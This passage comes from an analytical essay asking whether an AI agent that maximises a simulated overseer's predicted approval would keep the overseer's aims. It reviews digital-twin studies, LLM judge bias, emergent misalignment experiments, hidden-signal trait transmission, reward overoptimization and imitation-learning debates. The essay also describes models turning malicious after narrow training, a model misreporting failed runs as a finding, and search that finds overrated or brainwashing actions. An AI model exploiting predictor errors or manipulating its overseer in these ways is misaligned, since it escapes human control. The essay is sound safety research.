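The study also compared the twins with random answers, but not with simulations given only a person's demographics. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) added that comparison in a larger study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with the person's earlier answers in its prompt. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for GPT-4.1 with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. Hundreds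 of further answers about a person therefore added 0.002, which could easily be chance.

The twins captured differences between people somewhat better. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers averaged 0.20 across outcomes, against 0.15 with demographics alone. Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

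Arthur needs to rank actions as one particular person would, which neither measure tests. If the approval predictor rates every action 0.1 too high, its accuracy falls but Arthur still chooses the same action. The original version of the interview study came closer to testing this ability, because it correlated answers across questions for each participant. As Peng and colleagues note, it reported a much higher correlation. But nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions, so a model can score well on that measure even if it captures little about the individual.

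A newer model may partly explain why personal information helped so much in one study and so little in the other, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no real improvement. The kind of question probably matters more. Park and colleagues point out that survey answers may predict attitudes well because the two are so similar, whereas the mega-study put people in new situations. For Hugh, a routine email resembles the attitude survey, while an offer to let a supplier's software place his orders resembles the new situations in the mega-study.

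Some of the error would remain with any model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on everyone's full profile and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29, so even a long questionnaire seems to leave out much of what determines a person's answer.

An approval predictor would have an advantage here because it would learn from Hugh's own past ratings. The closest study is *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), in which simulated twins of 301 young adult smokers used each person's earlier ratings of messages to predict new ones. The twins' scores varied widely from message to message, which the paper takes as a sign that they had picked up individual preferences, although noise would also produce variation.

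### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose one approval predictor's ratings are each off by about 0.1, randomly too high or too low, while another always rates technology 0.1 too favourably. Both could get the same accuracy score on a set of questions about technology. But if Arthur averaged 25 independent estimates from each, the first predictor's error would shrink to about 0.02, while the second's would stay at 0.1 no matter how many more estimates he added.

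Much of the twins' error was systematic. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from those of the person it represented, by 0.175 from those of the same model given no personal information, and by 0.132 from those of a model given only demographics. Peng and colleagues compare this to a Bayesian reasoner whose prior outweighs the evidence. A twin of Hugh might answer mostly like a typical business owner of his age and politics.

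Better information can reverse this bias, at least on attitudes. In the interview study, simulations given only demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations also given the interview and survey agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

Simulated people's attitudes are also too strongly correlated with one another. The average correlation between two attitudes was 0.12 among real participants, 0.36 in simulations from demographics, and 0.21 in the best simulations. Real people hold odd combinations of views, and a simulated Hugh may lack some of the real Hugh's. The twins in the mega-study also tended to give socially desirable answers, and were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted.

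One of the twins' biases, in favour of technology, would matter for the supplier's offer. The twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented, and rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. If Hugh would rate refusing the software at 0.50 and accepting it at 0.45, a bias of 0.1 towards technology would be enough to make Arthur accept it.

The twins were also too rational. They were nearly perfect on knowledge questions that people often got wrong, and they failed to reproduce the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. Peng and colleagues also tested the twins for the human tendency to stick with a default option. The twins showed it strongly in the famous version of the experiment but not in a new version, probably because the underlying model's training data described the famous one. In the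 interview study, richer information reduced seven measured distortions by roughly half but did not change the excess rationality in the games.

A simulated Hugh with this bias might be untroubled by the year of unsold garden chairs that still makes the real Hugh wary of suppliers. That is a mistake if the predictor should match Hugh as he is now, but it may not be if the predictor should match Hugh after several hours of thought, who might no longer be wary.

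### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model on human choices instead of adding personal information to a prompt. The training data covered 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. For each choice, the model received a written description of the experiment and what the person had already done in it.

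Centaur gave a typical probability of about 64% to the choices made by participants it had not seen in training. The figure was 56% for the same language model before this training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when researchers retold a familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships, or added a third option to a task with two. The study compared Centaur with other models but not with how consistently people make the same choices when retested, so it is hard to tell how much Centaur could improve.

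Critics object to the further claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test that looks only at outputs could rate a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one as equivalent.

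The best evidence for human-like processing comes from brain scans. Training on human choices made the network's internal activity a better predictor of brain activity in people doing one of the tasks, although its training data included no scans. This suggests that the network represents some of the same information as a brain. It could still use that information quite differently, so I think the critics are right that human-like processing is unproven.

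The criticism is partly reassuring for an approval predictor, because a system that predicts Hugh without using anything like his reasoning may not contain a simulated Hugh.

### Models that grade work

Language models already grade essays, code and one another's answers, which is much closer to the approval predictor's job than filling in surveys. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, automated graders agree with human experts about the quality of complex work 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. A grader might be further from any one person than this five-point gap suggests, because Hugh presumably agrees with himself more often than two experts agree with each other. Agreement was also highest on the work of weaker models, which is easy to tell from human work. Arthur would often face the harder task of choosing among several good drafts.

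Grading also depends on noticing faults, and models can miss serious ones in their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group sets for its employees. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of the group's graphics but still drew a chart crammed with information, while a human designer drew a simple one. If a model judges charts with the same poor sense of clarity, it may rate its own cluttered chart highly.

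Some model judges favour their own answers over other models', perhaps simply because they miss their own mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing each judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of a similarly capable model. This removed nearly all the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant bias on multiple-choice exam questions.

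The direction of the bias also varies. Among the 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no measurable bias. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer would barely help, since revealing it changed the bias by only about eight percent.

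If Arthur wrote all three replies to the supplier, adding the same bonus to each would not change which one it sends. The bias would matter if one option were to leave the reply to Hugh, because Arthur might undervalue Hugh's own writing and consult him too rarely.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and found that they scored identical stories differently, though they only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character. All these judges are general-purpose models, and training on thousands of Hugh's ratings should correct some of their biases, most reliably for the kinds of action he has rated.

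### From quick answers to considered aims

Participants in *Twin-2K-500* spent about two hours on the 500 questions in the first three rounds, or roughly 15 seconds on each. Arthur asks what Hugh would think after several hours, about a thousand times as long. A retest shows whether a person's quick answer is stable, not whether they would still give it after hours of thought. Short surveys also don't test whether a model can stay in character that long, and personas can drift over long conversations.

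Survey answers are also only indirect evidence of aims, since two reasoners who want different things can answer every question the same way. A better test is to change an action's consequences and see whether the predicted response changes as the person's does. The interview study did something similar with five published experiments, which varied a scenario, for instance whether someone had caused harm on purpose, and measured how much people's reactions changed. The best simulations ranked the five effects by size nearly correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. These effects are averages over a thousand people, so they don't show whether the model would get the size of any one person's reaction right.

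## How errors in the model change what the simulated overseer wants

Today's models of particular people make systematic errors, such as overstating how readily those people accept new technology. An error like this distorts a simulated overseer's aims, but we can't tell from the size of the error how bad the simulation's choices would be. It might make slightly worse choices than the real overseer, or it might want something the real overseer would hate.

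### From exact to inexact imitation

In 2018, Yudkowsky criticised a later plan of Christiano's for building capable systems out of many imitated people, but conceded that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the same alignment properties as that human. If Hugh would hand back great power after borrowing it, so would an exact copy of him. Yudkowsky would not trust a system trained to maximise Hugh's approval in the same way, however decent Hugh was.

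His reason is what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves Rubik's cubes. They can easily check whether a program does this (property X), so they can train for it. They would find it much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as switch the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person avoids the problem, because its work contains only what the person would have put there.

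Yudkowsky asked how fast this protection disappears as the imitation becomes less exact, and thought the answer depended on what "close" means. If it means that the imitation's outputs differ from the person's by small numerical amounts, he expected the protection to disappear very quickly once something clever searched for the differences. Arthur does this kind of search. Suppose the approval predictor matches Hugh on 990 of 1,000 candidate actions, but rates the other ten 1 where Hugh would rate them 0. Its average error is only 0.01, but if no other action scores 1, Arthur takes one of those ten.

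Yudkowsky was much less worried about an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, provided the developers knew it differed in no other way. The digital-twin studies give little reason to expect that lower intelligence would be an imitation's only error, since the twins were also too agreeable and too rational.

An imitation that is only good enough to pass for human may still cause harms that a human judge can't detect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* gives an example. The researchers made a copy of GPT-4.1 broadly malicious by training it on insecure code. They had it write sequences of numbers and threw out any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (California's penal code for murder). Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned, although a person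 reading them would see only numbers.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but thought it implausible and did not rely on it. He thought misalignment was "the result of specific optimization pressures", not of inaccuracy alone, so an imitation trained without those pressures could make mistakes everywhere without working against anyone. He hoped to catch anything harmful beyond X by letting a more capable overseer inspect the weaker system's reasoning, and by searching for situations where the system would behave badly.

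His reply works less well for Arthur, because searching for the highest rating puts optimization pressure on every mistake in the predictor, even if the simulated Hugh is merely clumsy. Penalising an optimizer for straying from an imitation may not solve this. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that this common safeguard becomes unreliable when the imitation is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person.

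### A planner that is almost the human one

A learner could also copy the way a person plans but get one part wrong. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because human decisions come from planning, a flexible model trained to imitate them, with a preference for simple explanations, should learn a good approximation of the planning process. But it probably won't learn the process exactly, so it may end up with a planner that pursues something the human does not want. For example, the human might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or stop caring about gains above some maximum, and the model might learn the planning without the limit.

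Simplicity favours dropping a limit on a goal because the limit is an extra instruction. "Make as much profit as possible" is shorter than "make as much profit as possible over the next ten years, up to five million dollars". In the discussion under Michael Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger later explained that the worry was superhuman planning, which is probably simpler than human planning. Krueger pictured a network suddenly learning to plan and learning the human limits and rules of thumb only afterwards, with a dangerous period in between.

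Krueger was unsure how much the problem mattered and listed three objections. People decide partly on information that the model lacks, so what it learns may look very different from human planning. The errors may also be fairly harmless. Finally, developers could choose a type of model that can't easily represent planning, but an approval predictor needs planning to handle unfamiliar contracts.

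### Two planners that agree throughout training

Suppose a human discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step of delay, while a model of that human has learned a factor of 0.99. The value of a delayed reward is its size times the discount factor raised to the number of steps. Every choice in the training data is between 1 unit now and at least 2 units within five steps.

| Alternative to 1 unit now | Value to the human (0.9) | Value to the model (0.99) | Choices |
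|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units after 1 step | 1.80 | 1.98 | Both wait |
| 2 units after 5 steps | 1.18 | 1.90 | Both wait |
| 2 units after 10 steps | 0.70 | 1.81 | Only the model waits |
| 10 units after 30 steps | 0.42 | 7.40 | Only the model waits |

The model makes every training choice correctly. But when offered 10 units after thirty steps, it waits, even though the human values that reward at less than half of what is available now. The model is more patient than the human, but it isn't cleverer or plotting anything. If each step is three months, an approval predictor with this fault would tie up Hugh's money for seven and a half years while he has wages to pay.

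Many other models would do equally well in training. A discount factor γ fits every choice if 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, which is true of any factor above about 0.87. A factor of exactly 1, which means no discounting, fits too and is the simplest to describe. A learner biased toward simple explanations could therefore leave discounting out, much as in Krueger's example.

### What the data can rule out

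Cohen and Hutter reject Krueger's argument. They ask how a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. Even a person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper behaves nothing like an optimal planner, which would seize the world's resources to make sure of the result. Cohen had earlier put a version of this argument to Krueger. He said that modelling a human as a superhuman planner, whatever the goal, predicts behaviour that no human has shown, so a learner should discard that hypothesis at once. Krueger called this a very good argument but had not decided whether it settled the matter.

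Even if every recorded action is optimal in a few contexts, Cohen and Hutter argue that a learner has to explain the whole dataset, and that it would be cumbersome to assume optimal planning in those contexts and human planning in the rest. They also argue that an advanced algorithm would probably correct a wrong explanation that is very similar to the right one, because the change needed is small and training rewards explanations for fitting the data.

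This is convincing for planners that differ greatly from humans. For the over-patient model, it depends on whether the training data register the difference, and they may do so even where both planners prefer to wait. Real people choose somewhat randomly. A standard model of this, called noisy rationality, gives the probability of waiting as:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V − 1)/T))

Here V is the value of the delayed reward, 1 is the value of the immediate one, and T measures how random the choices are. With T at 0.5, the human waits five steps for 2 units 59% of the time, while the model predicts 86%. Each such choice provides about 0.31 bits of evidence against the model on average, so a hundred of them would multiply the odds in favour of the correct discount factor by more than two billion. Hugh's ratings could reveal the difference faster, since values of 1.18 and 1.90 would produce different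 ratings even when they lead to the same choice.

A hard limit is much more difficult to detect. Suppose Hugh ignores anything more than ten years away, and every decision in the training data plays out within five. A model of him without this limit would predict his choices, ratings and even random slips exactly as well as a model with it. Training would therefore produce no error that could correct the wrong model, so Cohen and Hutter's reply doesn't cover the case. The learner would have to rely on general information about people, which might be a poor guide if Hugh is unusual.

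Matthew Barnett made a similar objection in an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper. Their opening argument relies on the fact that no human has taken control of humanity. Barnett attributed this to a lack of ability, and said we have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly had the power. Another participant replied that most people given $10 million would not take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Neither could point to an observation that would settle the disagreement. Barnett still agreed that imitation learners are probably safe, mainly because they are unlikely to have such power.

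Rare differences can also be very hard to detect. Yudkowsky imagined a predictor that assigns a millionth of its probability to harmful messages. It predicts ordinary messages almost as well as an honest predictor, so each comparison with a real human lowers its odds by only about one part in a million. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would take about seven million comparisons. In the plan he was criticising, each comparison involved a person thinking for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, though he called it a tricky mathematical problem.

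### Errors about values and errors about quirks

Two imitations of Hugh can have the same amount of error even if one gets only his typing mistakes wrong and the other gets his values wrong. Training rewards whatever improves prediction, which may not be what matters most for safety. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised this problem in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* and saw no good way to make a predictor focus on a person's values and strategic reasoning instead of stray memories and odd biases. A goal-seeking AI could be dangerous with only a rough model of human values, so Dai expected a safe imitation to require more precision than a capable AI and to take longer to build.

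Cohen expected the remaining errors to be mostly about quirks, because a person's task and general approach to it determine most of what they do. That is plausible for routine work, where values make little difference. It is less reassuring when Hugh has to weigh money against control, since his values then determine the answer.

Cohen also gave four reasons why moderate errors about values would not be catastrophic:

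- Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error.
- People pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, so imitations of them would too.
- The people operating the imitations would control their incentives.
- An imitation that knew how its values differed from the real person's would have to contain an accurate model of that person. The accurate model alone would be simpler and predict better, so training should favour it.

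The last reason implies that a simulated Hugh with distorted aims would think his aims were Hugh's and would have no motive to hide them. But he would still give the wrong ratings, and Arthur would search thoroughly for the action he rated highest.

### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

Some uncertainty about Hugh's aims would remain even if a learner knew everything he would do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour, then:

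p(R) = π

The learner observes only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Hugh's refusal of the supplier's offer might mean that he values control and chooses sensibly. It might also mean that he hates control and always picks what he likes least, or that he wants nothing and his planner produces his usual behaviour regardless of reward.

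Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any planner and reward function that fit Hugh must together generate his behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A planner that ignores its reward function and outputs the behaviour is close to this minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to tell Hugh's values from their exact opposite.

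Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the form and strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

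The result is harmless for a predictor that only has to reproduce behaviour it already knows perfectly, because every explanation that fits gives the same ratings, including the one with reversed values. But Arthur needs Hugh's considered ratings, and the training data may contain mostly quick ones. A predictor might estimate the considered ratings by giving Hugh's apparent values to a more careful planner, but it would then have to separate his values from his mistakes. His wariness of suppliers since the garden chairs could be a bias that he would overcome with time to think, or it could reflect how much he dislikes worrying about stock. His quick ratings might fit either explanation.

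If the model reversed Hugh's values, the more careful planner would recommend what he hates most, but the first few considered ratings he actually gave would reveal such a large error. Considered ratings are also behaviour, so a modest number of them could help with subtler confusions. They would have to cover the trade-off in doubt, though, because ratings of routine emails would provide little evidence about his attitude to suppliers.

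### What brain damage suggests

*Human Minds are Fragile*, a 2015 essay, uses brain damage to argue that small errors in a simulated person could be serious. It claims that magnetic tampering with the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, could produce a would-be serial killer, and that removing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people extremely utilitarian. If slight physical changes can alter moral intuitions this much, a simulation may have to be extremely accurate to preserve them. The essay suggests that simulating a person well enough could be harder than teaching a machine values directly.

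Readers disputed the evidence. One pointed out that even if many serial killers have a damaged amygdala, most people with such damage may not become killers. Another noted that magnetic stimulation can reliably make particular fingers twitch and briefly stop a person from speaking, but that this is far from changing what they want. He or she agreed that some brain damage has extreme effects, but added that researchers are still poor at predicting how an injury will affect a particular person.

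Christiano's early proposals to rely on a simulated person were one target of the essay. He accepted that small faults could ruin a simulation but thought this made the problem easier, because a faulty simulation makes bad predictions and observations of the real person quickly rule it out. He noted that randomly changing bits in a computer's memory would also make it malfunction, but this doesn't make a normal computer hard to predict.

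His answer works for faults that affect a wide range of behaviour. Damage that altered only certain moral judgements would be harder to notice, because the simulated Hugh might answer every email normally until a real dilemma came up. Unlike random damage, errors left over from training tend to be ones that do not show up in the data, because training removes those that do. Comparing predictions with Hugh's actual ratings is therefore most useful when it includes kinds of question missing from training.

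### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Experiments on language models show that training on one narrow kind of behaviour can shift a model's apparent values in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

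*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the reason the examples implied for writing it seems to have mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, while correct advice had none. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment,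 although a single-number reward carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training may draw on a representation the model already has.

The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each kind, they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

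Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If a model deceived in 50% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, Δ would be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes may be partly misleading, because Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of general ability and the training method could alter only some parts of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Training on matched harmless answers had almost no effect.

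Insecure code, the original cause, had surprisingly little effect on these eight models. On average, it produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but the measure for discrimination rose by 0.18. A short test can therefore completely miss a change in values, so a handful of questions may not be enough to check an approval predictor.

### Competing explanations for the broad change

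One explanation, the persona account, is that narrow training changes the character a model acts out. Wang and colleagues tested this by adjusting the internal feature behind most of the change in GPT-4o, which they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken during training, and that reactivating some of them can restore good behaviour.

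On this account, a small error about Hugh could make the predictor simulate a different kind of person. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and describe a more local effect. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The further away a question was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to act out an evil persona did not produce this pattern.

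The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted an internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned, so at least some of these models do not share a single mechanism. If the same holds for an approval predictor, an error about one supplier contract would mostly distort its predictions on similar questions, though the questions a network represents as similar may not be the ones a person would expect.

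Researchers also disagree about how easily the change can be undone. Wang and colleagues fully reversed the effect of insecure code with about 200 good examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally quick recovery but traces it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, their models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The paper concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied.

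### How far this resembles an error about Hugh

In these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on thousands of examples that were bad in the same way. An approval predictor would instead learn mostly from honest ratings, and its errors would come from gaps and noise. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. Natural human-written data produced it only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A few mistaken ratings from Hugh would therefore probably not make his simulation broadly misaligned.

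The closer parallel is the educational version of the insecure code, in which a different apparent purpose prevented the broad change. An approval predictor also has to infer the reasons for Hugh's ratings, often without information that he has. Suppose his lawyer tells him to admit nothing during a dispute, so he gives high ratings to several replies that avoid mentioning a defect. If the predictor never sees the lawyer's advice, it may infer that Hugh doesn't mind misleading people, and predict high ratings for evasive replies to other customers too.

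## What happens on questions the overseer never faced

An approval predictor can be wrong about Hugh's reasons even for ratings he has given. It has less evidence to use when Arthur asks about something Hugh has never considered. Arthur will often ask such questions, because the highest-rated action may be one that nobody has tried.

### A familiar pattern in an unfamiliar case

Suppose the owner of a rival firm dies, and the family asks Hugh to run both businesses for a year. The predictor has learned that Hugh likes extra revenue and being in control, so it rates accepting at 0.9. Hugh would think about it from scratch. He might worry about taking advantage of a grieving family, a concern that never came up in thousands of ratings of emails and contracts. He might also refuse to give a number until he has met the family, but a predictor trained only on numbers will still output one.

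This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. It affects reward models under much milder conditions. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the best model's rankings were only about 60% consistent when the same prompts were reworded. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) tested ten reward models on open-ended prompts and ranked them in a substantially different order than standard benchmarks do.

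Even the layout of the input can affect a reward model's accuracy. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a reward model score a fixed set of answers to mathematics problems. Its rank accuracy was 74% when it was given each question with its answer, and 58% when it was given only the answer. When they kept the usual chat format but masked the question, rank accuracy was 70%, so much of the loss seems to come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing question.

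Whether distribution shift produces different aims depends on how the predictor works. If it adds 0.2 for revenue and 0.2 for control, its rating of 0.9 is simply wrong and doesn't reflect different aims. But if it contains a planner that has never had to weigh the interests of a grieving family, that planner chooses as a more ruthless Hugh would.

### Why the winning action is usually overrated

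The action with the highest predicted rating is more likely than the others to have an error in its favour.

Suppose Arthur compares 10,000 actions that Hugh would rate equally, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.85, so the action with the highest predicted rating is overrated by an average of 3.85 × 0.1, or about 0.39. The average would be about 0.08 with three actions and 0.49 with a million. The overrating grows as Arthur compares more actions, but more and more slowly.

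Usually some actions really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

average overrating of the winner = (1 − h²) × σ × κ + c

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted ratings, κ is the expected maximum (3.85 for 10,000 actions), h² is the share of the variance in predictions that reflects real differences, and c is the average error common to all the actions. Suppose true merit also varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and c is zero. Then σ is about 0.14, h² is one half, and the top-rated action's predicted rating is 0.54 above average. Half of that is real, so Arthur finds an action much better than average but overrates it by 0.27.

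A predictor could correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average in proportion to the estimate's unreliability. If it did so perfectly, the top-rated option would no longer be overrated on average. But that would require an accurate measure of how unreliable the predictor is on questions unlike any it was trained on.

If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the variance is independent, and the overrating from selection in the example with equally good actions falls from 0.39 to 0.19. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the ratings together, so it doesn't affect which action wins. Correlation helps less when only actions of the same kind have correlated errors. Suppose the 10,000 actions fall into 100 kinds, and all actions of one kind share the same error. The winner is then overrated by about 0.25, and so is every other action of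 its kind. Comparing the winner with its closest alternatives won't reveal the mistake, and Arthur may repeat it whenever he meets that kind of action.

Such shared errors are most likely where past data varied little. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows this for models with regularization, which stabilizes estimates by keeping them close to a default. Suppose all Hugh's past contracts ran for about a year. A regularized predictor might learn to ignore contract length, because length never made a difference in the data. If suppliers offer bigger discounts for longer contracts, Arthur will then choose the longest contract available.

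### The most extreme errors matter most

The damage from selection depends on the few actions with the highest scores. Gui and colleagues proved this for best-of-N sampling. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A test on 100 random actions would probably miss a fault that affects only one action in 10,000, but 63% of searches through 10,000 actions would include at least one action with the fault. If the fault gives that action the highest score, Arthur will choose it.

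When errors are independent of true merit, the outcome depends on how often very large ones occur:

- With normally distributed errors, a larger search keeps finding better actions on average.
- With Laplace errors, where large mistakes are more common, the improvement levels off.
- With heavier tails still, a very high score reveals almost nothing about merit, and the winner ends up no better than a random choice.

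The outcome can be worse than random if the predictor makes its largest errors on bad actions. This seems a real danger for Arthur, because bad actions may be ones that Hugh would never consider and the predictor therefore knows little about. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an estimate of when this starts to matter. If good and bad actions have average scores μ_g and μ_b, with standard deviations σ_g and σ_b, the best-scoring bad action catches up with the best-scoring good one at roughly:

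n* = exp[(μ_g − μ_b)² / 2(σ_b − σ_g)²]

Suppose the good actions average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the bad ones average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Choosing among three drafts would be fairly safe, while choosing among 10,000 would not.

Failures of this kind seem uncommon in current reward models, at least in small searches. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 candidate answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. With InternLM2-7B, taking the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 17 percentage points worse than picking one at random. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a measure designed for the top scores, so standard tests give some warning.

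Training a model on a judge's scores optimizes those scores much harder than picking the best of 32 does. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded its answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

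When Yang and colleagues randomly dropped some of the criteria at each step, the late scores on science questions were up to 7 points higher, which reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

Christiano's random checks are well suited to this problem, because Hugh rates actions that Arthur has chosen. If those actions are overrated by 0.39 on average, a few dozen checks should reveal it, whereas a test on randomly drawn actions would show an average error of zero. The checks work only if Hugh can judge the chosen action correctly.

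Selection by itself produces wrong ratings but does not create new aims. If the predictor already contains a simulated reasoner with distorted aims, however, Arthur's search will tend to find the actions on which that reasoner's aims differ most from Hugh's, so a small difference in aims could have a large effect on what Arthur does.

### A virtual Hugh with a dial

Even an exact copy of Hugh would not remove the problem. One reader of Christiano's proposal imagined a computer with unlimited power and a scan of Hugh accurate to the atom. For every action Arthur could take, a fresh copy of this simulated Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. Arthur takes the action with the highest setting. The reader expected this procedure to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving.

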